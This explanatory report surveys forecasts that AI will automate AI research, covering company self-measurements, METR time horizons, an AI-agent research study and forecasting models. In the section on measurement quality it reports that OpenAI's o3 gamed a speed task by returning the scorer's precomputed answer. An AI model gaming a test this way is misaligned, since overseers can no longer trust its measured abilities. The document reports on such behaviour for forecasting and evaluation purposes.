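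OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind* on the same day. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he described growing dangers from faster AI progress, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, and wanted mandatory safety rules. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his own essay that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry. He also called for regulation and a broader slowdown, according to *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary). Both essays are mainly appeals to slow down. Amodei had been more specific about timing in January 2026, when he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation.

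Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in June 2026, gives no date or probability for full recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark think AI progress is unlikely to stall. They expect AI to do most of the work of AI research while people still choose the direction and judge the results, and they call it "plausible" that AI systems will go on to build their own successors. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the post as saying that AI systems "could become capable enough" to do so in the near future. A month earlier, writing under his own name, Clark had said that AI would more likely than not build its own successors within about two and a half years. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published the June post as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

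Chan and colleagues are the broadest group to take a position. The 22 of them include Clark, Pachocki, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, "and possibly all of it", and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. They give no probability for either most or all of it being automated.

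| Who | Kind of statement | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Probability | A frontier model can train its successor without people | 30% for 2027, 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | Goal | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Amodei | Possibility | One generation of AI builds the next by itself | One to two years from January 2026 |
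| Anthropic | Possibility | AI systems design and build their own successors | No date |
| Chan and colleagues | Prediction without a probability | AI does most AI research | Within a few years |
| Chan and colleagues | Possibility | AI does all AI research | Within a few years |

These opinions are not independent. Clark wrote the newsletter and co-wrote Anthropic's post, and he and Pachocki are both among the 22 authors. The newsletter and the post make the same central argument, and both use Thomas Edison's saying that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration.

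### Clark's argument

Clark used public information, mostly scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). He admits that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them.

He starts with programming, because AI systems are software. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix real bugs in open-source programs given the code and a bug report, the best score rose from about 2% to 93.9% in under three years. He also cites METR's finding that by early 2026 AI could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Much of a researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, so he argues that AI can now do many of them.

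He then turns to skills closer to research.

| Test | What the AI system does | Earlier best result | Later best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reruns the code behind a published paper and reproduces the results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Builds machine-learning systems for 75 online data-science competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
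| Anthropic's speed test | Rewrites code that trains a small language model so that it runs faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |

A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code in Anthropic's speed test run four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the 52-fold gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and that the comparison with a person is more informative. The 52-fold figure does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

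PostTrainBench is closer to the event that Clark is predicting. It gives AI agents small language models and a fixed amount of time to train them further, then compares the results with versions of the same models that professional researchers trained. By April 2026 the best agents' models scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the professionals' models. Clark describes this as about half the human gain, which is right only if the models would have scored close to zero before the extra training. If they started higher, the agents achieved less than half.

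He also cites Anthropic's experiment on weaker models supervising stronger ones. The AI agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of compute, while the two human researchers closed 23%. But people chose the problem and how to score the results, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Clark concludes from this that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety". He is less sure about research. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but argues that it may not need to. Ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along every few years. In between, people make a working system larger, fix what breaks, and make it larger again. He thinks an uncreative AI system could do that too, though progress would be slower than with new insights.

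Creativity is the weakest part of Clark's argument, and he is open about it. He favors 2028 over 2027 because of the need for creativity, and in May 2026 he had little evidence that AI was creative. Mathematicians had tried a Google system on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. AI has since gone well beyond that in mathematics. Clark also concedes that mathematics and computer science may be unusually easy for AI, because a computer can often check the answer. He points out that nothing as impressive has followed "Move 37", a famously original move by Google's Go program AlphaGo in 2016.

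A computer can score every test in the table. AI companies can train models on tasks like these, so we should expect models to improve faster on them than on work that only an expert can judge. METR researchers found an example of this gap in their March 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. The software's maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI-written pull requests ("PRs") that passed the benchmark's tests. Tests can show that a bug is gone, but maintainers also want code they can read and build on. Chan and colleagues cite the study as a reason why high scores may not make people more productive.

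Clark's 60% is a judgement, not a calculation from the scores. Someone who accepted every number in his essay could still say 20% if they thought new ideas mattered more. Clark says that if his prediction hasn't come true by the end of 2028, he will conclude that today's methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new. His estimate implies up to a 40% chance of that outcome.

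### How the companies measure their own automation

Anthropic and OpenAI have data that outsiders lack. They also choose the definitions, and some of the measurements use their own models as judges.

| Measure | Definition | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Lines added to Anthropic's main code that it can attribute to Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic, by automatic count |
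| Success on open-ended coding tasks | Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model |
| Research that Claude "leads" | Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic, using its own models and internal records |
| Agent working time | Eight-hour days of AI running time for each day of human work | 3.1 (August 2026) | OpenAI |
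| Research "intern" | AI does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Goal reached (September 2026) | OpenAI |

The share of code written by AI is the easiest of these measures to count but one of the hardest to interpret. Anthropic thinks 80% is conservative, because its software misses some of Claude's code and people did not write all of the rest by hand. But AI makes it cheap to produce code that nobody would have paid a person to write. Before it published *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guessed in another post that engineers whose AI tools write 90% of their code are less than twice as productive as before.

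In March 2026 Anthropic also asked its researchers how much AI increased their output. The median estimate among 130 of them was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

There is also disagreement about how much a fourfold gain would speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that its progress would double only if the gain were about ten times larger. The Redwood post gave a lower guess, that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. In August 2026 Anthropic still did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By November it was telling investors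 that it might soon reach its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

To test research judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

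However, these were moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is evidence of progress if the judge is reliable, but the results don't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic's figure of 26% attracted the most attention. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no person involved.

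Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 5 as an AI system finding the problem for itself, working out what to do, testing a solution and putting it into use. Clark's forecast needs level 5 for every necessary step. A rising share at level 4 does not show how close that is, because a person still writes the instruction and so decides what is worth doing.

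The increase over six months is still striking, though the exact numbers are uncertain. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents and had its own models rate them. If those ratings are too high, they may have been equally inflated in February and August, in which case the increase would be more reliable than the individual scores. But staff may have changed how they write about their work as they used AI more.

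OpenAI's announcement that it had reached its intern goal is harder to check, because the company doesn't say what success rate would have counted. It reports that on tasks whose outcome could be determined, success rates generally rose from January to July, as judged by an AI classifier. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. This may fit the company's definition of an intern, since interns also need help, but a system that needs this help is still some way from a researcher who can work alone for several days.

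The other numbers in the announcement mainly show heavy use. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day. The number of experiments per person is the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI points out that its compute has also grown a lot in that time. The figure of 3.1 working days compares only running time, and eWeek rightly warns that it does not mean agents could replace three researchers for each one employed. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. People there still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

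### An independent test

Most tests of AI research ask a system to improve a numerical score. Researchers have also submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. Researchers submitted three such papers to a workshop, and one passed peer review. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck, even for papers written by humans. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee.

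Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried another method. They gave an AI agent the main questions from two good NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agent could not find the answers online. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

One question was about the personas language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional compute for experiments, and web access.

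The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on changing data got a 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They had searched the literature, rented and repaired computing systems, run hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The authors also thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents struggled when those ideas met a setback. The agent on the data question considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, after small tests on artificial data. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of trying something new, it wrote a paper claiming that the approach could not work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original study, called this "a huge leap". The agent on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

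The agents also made little use of the helpful criticism they received. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own review tool never accepted either paper. It identified many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers were also too long for the conference.

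Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first setup was the problem. This agent did find a real dataset to work with, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in a little over two days.

Before the runs, twelve of the study's co-authors predicted the results. Their median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that the authors would at least weakly accept. But they were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered that question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and the agents didn't.

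Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. These caveats don't make it likely that the papers were good, because the reviewers' main complaints were about basic reasoning and choice of data. It is less clear whether more time would have helped. The original authors had months and the agents had six days, but the agents did not use all their resources.

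The models tested are a bigger limitation. Anthropic had restricted its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5, on frontier AI research, so the team could not test it properly, and companies have since released more capable models such as GPT-6. The result shows what good publicly available agents could do in mid-2026 and is little help in predicting what agents will be able to do in 2028.

Kirgis and colleagues also agree with Clark that AI can do the engineering but lacks an ability that human researchers have. Clark thinks AI can improve itself without that ability, by repeating the routine work of scaling and fixing. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like those in their study. The rejected conference papers point to a serious obstacle if building a successor requires someone to notice that a whole line of work is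 failing and find another, but not if it requires only thousands of small, measurable improvements.

### The dissenters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who also worked on the test, gave the fullest version of the sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them. They accept that recursive self-improvement may be possible. But AI developers have long used AI in their work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automated share of that work to keep rising gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins.

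They also question whether more research means faster progress. The number of AI papers has grown enormously, yet most of the field has concentrated on the transformer despite its known limitations. A company with a million AI researchers could have the same problem if they all pursued similar ideas. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents abandoned their more ambitious ideas, which is consistent with this worry, though two cases are too few to establish it.

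Anthropic's data fit poorly with the word "gradually". A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, even if the judge was generous. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that humans still supervise the work, and that the remaining human decisions will become the bottleneck. This has already happened on a small scale at Anthropic, where human review of code began to slow the company down as Claude produced more of it.

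Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years, argues that a system trained mainly to predict text does not acquire the understanding of the physical world that people and animals use to plan. He thinks human-level AI will need different designs, which learn from video and other sensory data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules.

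The strongest version of their case about AI research is that today's systems could become excellent at improving language models and still be unable to find what should replace them. Each successor would then be a better language model with the same basic limits. Anthropic lists this among the ways that progress could stall, but Favaro and Clark think it unlikely because none of the trends they measure has levelled off so far.

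Even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, Clark could still win his bet. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, and Chan and colleagues expect it to be automated before most other work because success is often easy to measure. A system can train a language model without knowing how to load a dishwasher. Marcus's objection applies more directly, because research partly involves dealing with situations nobody has met before.

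Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving software team, is less sceptical than LeCun or Marcus. He said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He had just written a compact program for training a language model and found coding agents of little use for it, because his code was unlike most of what they had learned from. He also said, drawing on his experience with cars, that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the beginning, and that going from 90% to 99%, and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work each time.

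Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the difficulty with his program is now weak evidence. In 2026 Karpathy himself released Autoresearch, a system in which an AI agent repeatedly changes a small model's training code to improve a fixed score. His point about reliability has held up better. If building a successor took 100 steps in a row, an AI system that got each one right 99% of the time would complete them all without a mistake in only about 37% of attempts. Systems that can correct their own mistakes would do better, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at correcting technical errors and not at recognising that their whole approach had failed.

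Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and stronger models. If the original authors began to accept the results, the sceptics would lose one of their best pieces of evidence. Clark's forecast would look worse if the share of work that AI leads kept rising through 2027 while people still chose nearly all of the problems.

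## How far ahead can the measured trends be extended?

Most forecasts that AI will automate AI research within a few years come from extending a curve. Chan and colleagues write that some "tentative extrapolations" put the automation of months-long research projects at mid-2028. That date comes from extending METR's chart of time horizons, which Clark also relied on. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

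### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is based on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a working day. Each task comes with full instructions, and a computer can check the result. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would.

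Each AI model attempts every task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to its results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Going from 10 minutes to 20 therefore counts as the same size of step as going from 10 hours to 20. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

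P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes at its release in August 2025. Those two points make *b* about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 23% chance on the curve of completing a task that takes a person ten hours.

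The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do, judged by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for how long the system can work alone, but AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, even at a system's 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and succeeded on only some attempts at the rest.

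### The series and its doubling times

METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, re-estimated its figures in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. Later figures come from its updates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
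| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | |

GPT-5's figure rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours between the two versions, although the model had not changed. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, so the current values for the 2025 models differ slightly from those in the table.

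In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of the measurements on 20 November, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a summary from the news site The Information, which said that GPT-6 Astra and similar models can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

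There are several competing figures for how fast the horizon doubles.

| Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months (METR usually rounds this to 7) |
| METR, models since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, models since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| METR, November 2026 update | 3.6 months |
| A different set of machine-learning tasks, 2023 to 2026 | 4.8 months |

The last row comes from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. Two sets of tasks can give fairly similar rates of improvement but different time horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less reliable data to study other kinds of work, such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth, again with very different horizons.

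The measured speed also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task collection in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the old GPT-4 models scored lower on the new tasks and GPT-5 scored higher.

The fastest figure, the doubling time since 2024, probably looks shorter than it should. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The measured horizon therefore jumps when models pass through this range, as the best models of 2024 were doing. Above 30 minutes, he found that difficulty rises with each doubling as usually assumed, so his result does little to explain the growth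 from one hour to a working week.

### The arithmetic behind mid-2028

Chan and colleagues used a doubling time of about three months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and July 2028 is 29 months later. With a doubling time of *d* months, the horizon in July 2028 would be 12 × 2^(29/*d*) hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon in July 2028 | When it would reach three working months (500 hours) |
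|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,800 hours, or five working years | Mid-2027 |
| 4 months | 1,800 hours, or eleven working months | Late 2027 |
| 7 months | 210 hours, or five working weeks | Spring 2029 |

A difference of four months in the doubling time changes the projected horizon from five weeks to five years. But Chan and colleagues claim only that AI will manage projects of several months, so their claim could still hold if the trend slows down. A horizon of 500 hours by July 2028 requires a doubling time of 5.4 months or less, and every figure since 2023 is within that limit.

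METR's November update makes the prediction of "months-long tasks by mid-2028" slightly more likely to hold. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, AI systems would reach about 350 hours, or two working months, by July 2028 even if the doubling time returned to seven months. The prediction is therefore fairly cautious as a forecast of METR's chart. It is much less certain that an AI system with that score could carry out a research project of that length.

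### How good are the measurements?

The long tasks matter most for this extrapolation, and METR knows least about them. In the January version, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. The upper bound of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times the lower bound.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human task times would affect METR's results. METR's timings leave out people who tried a task and failed, and counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every test, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the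 whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

An error of that size would move the forecast dates by about five months if the doubling time is four months. The problem could be more serious if METR's contractors on the hardest tasks were more skilled than those on the easy ones, because the slope would then be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

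Models also sometimes cheat. In 2025 METR discovered that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program faster, had instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. METR now uses software to search for cheating, and people review the suspicious cases before it publishes a score. Any cheating they miss makes the measured horizon too long. METR also removed or rewrote some tasks in January, partly because they were easy to cheat on.

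### From half the time to nearly always

A company could not hand over a research project to a system that fails half the time unless someone could easily check the result. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the fitted curve, taken literally, puts its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the answer completely. As a rough estimate, though, the 50% horizon is about eight doublings longer than the 99% horizon, and eight doublings would take more than two and a half years at four months each.

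METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates, since the trends for 50% and 80% success are very similar. In that case, AI would still reach near-certain success on months-long projects, but years after it reaches 50%. Research may not need such reliability at every step, since a failed experiment wastes only time and compute if someone notices the failure.

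### Tidy tasks and real research

METR's tasks are also tidier than most research and don't require knowing a project's history. The human times are for people without that knowledge. A contractor new to the code may need a day for something its regular programmer does in an hour, so METR compares its tasks to work for a new employee.

The November update included some less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

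The best evidence on real research comes from inside AI companies. In a November 2026 update, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish real research tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models.

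In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data like these to argue that the popular forecasts are badly wrong. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations of METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations imply.

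OpenAI's percentages support him on the length of the time horizon and partly on how fast it grows. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the four numbers in the table gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Four percentages are a weak basis for a trend, and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times. Still, the agents seem to be getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones.

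Some of the gap in level comes from measuring different people. Naam notes that an expert in a field may do METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. A task that takes a contractor a week might then take an OpenAI researcher half a day, which is not far from the two hours estimated from the company's data.

If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about 40 hours in July 2028. At METR's faster rate of 3.6 months, it will reach about 125 hours. Extrapolating from real research tasks therefore gives projects of one to three weeks by mid-2028, instead of several months. Reaching three months would take until 2029 or 2030. Someone who trusts the company data more than METR's tasks should expect the milestone one or two years after the 2028 date Chan and colleagues suggest, which is still soon.

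### Can the growth continue?

All these calculations assume that horizons keep doubling at a steady rate. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. It also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. However, the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so nobody can tell from the measurements so far when growth will slow. METR points out that small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

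The companies have also increased their compute enormously over the period the chart covers. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argued in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows, they calculated in one case that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies. Their model assumes that AI does not accelerate its own research, but such acceleration could offset some of the delay.

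Data may run short too. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Training models on problems with checkable answers could make up for this on METR's tasks, though less so on other research.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Before anyone had charted time horizons, the most influential forecast of this kind used the human brain as a reference point. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, and then when falling costs and rising budgets would make that amount affordable.

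Cotra drew several possible answers to the first part from biology and called them anchors. A brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, so training an AI system would need about 10^24 operations if it took as much computation as a brain performs by the age of 30. It would need about 10^41 if it took as much as all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She gave most weight to anchors between these extremes, which combined the size of the brain with the amount of training that artificial neural networks seemed to require.

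For the second part, she assumed that better methods would halve the necessary compute every two to three years, that hardware would keep getting cheaper, and that companies would eventually spend a sizeable share of a rich country's income on one training run. Her median forecast was about 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the main objection to the anchors in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. The anchors were also so far apart that her result depended heavily on how she weighted them. GPT-4 later used perhaps twenty times the compute of the lowest anchor but was not transformative.

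Cotra's assumption about how fast methods would improve now looks too cautious. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation.

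Cotra now reasons mostly from METR's measurements. *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that in early 2026 she revised her month-old forecasts for software engineering because agents had improved faster than she expected. According to Clark, she thought at the time that a time horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable. At METR's latest doubling time, the horizon would grow from GPT-6 Astra's working week to about 85 hours by then, so her guess looks good.

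In November 2026 Cotra wrote that if the recent acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. This depends on AI research speeding itself up, and she didn't present it as her median. But she underestimated the speed of progress in 2020 and again in early 2026, and she has gone from a median thirty years away to taking seriously a date one year away. Sarma and colleagues report a similar shift among forecasters who use compute trends, whose central estimates for AGI are now in the 2030s.

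### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit run by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. Events in 2025 moved more slowly than in the scenario. In December 2025, the project replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario with a new one.

The model mainly predicts when there will be an automated coder, an AI that could replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. A forecaster chooses the current doubling time of METR's time horizons, whether later doublings will take less time, and how long a horizon an automated coder would need. The model also uses projections of compute and research staff. In the model, AI that does part of the coding speeds up later research.

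| Median for an automated coder | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland, a co-author |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The December dates were about three years later than those from the previous model, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In April, the team moved the medians earlier because new models had done better than expected on METR's tasks, and it shortened its estimate of the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months.

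By November Kokotajlo was more alarmed, writing that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article names METR's study of Anthropic as the most influential new evidence behind such warnings.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and data in April, but their medians were two years apart. The difference comes from inputs that nobody can measure yet, above all how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the model, built by a METR researcher, which gave about 2032 for near-full automation of AI research.

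The strongest published criticism, made in June 2025 by a physicist who writes under the name titotal, concerns the shape of the curve in the original model. In one of the model's main variants, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, much as they fitted into four years in Solomonoff's model. At that rate, a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to about 29 working years by July 2028, compared with eleven working months if every doubling takes four months.

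titotal pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity at nearly the same date wherever it starts. A model that could only do tasks of 12 seconds in February 2026 would also have an infinite horizon 40 months later. The measured horizon, which looks like the model's main evidence, therefore has little influence on the date. He also argued that the team had no good evidence for the 10% and that the curve did not fit earlier data well.

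Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the idea that the curve bends upwards. Someone who can carry out a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year project, while going from one minute to two may require learning something new. And if AI eventually does every kind of task better than people, however long the task, its horizon by METR's definition will be infinite, which an ordinary exponential never reaches.

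His argument is reasonable, but we can't tell from it when the bend will come, or whether it will come within the range that matters for automating AI research. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Evidence since then has been mixed. In August 2025, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted that the original model's rising curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes at that point, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the curve. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only months late. But according to Naam, under the fast version of the 2025 forecast, AI would also complete tasks several months long by late 2026. METR's newest 50% horizon is about a week.

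If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about five working months by the end of 2027. The fast version of the 2025 forecast put it at more than a year by then. To tell which is closer, METR will need tasks that take people months, and timings of people doing them.

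## Would automated AI research keep speeding itself up?

Whether automated AI research would keep speeding itself up depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software (everything in an AI system except the chips, including its design, training methods and data) gives a company more and better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would make an intelligence explosion certain, but it would happen only if the first effect were stronger.

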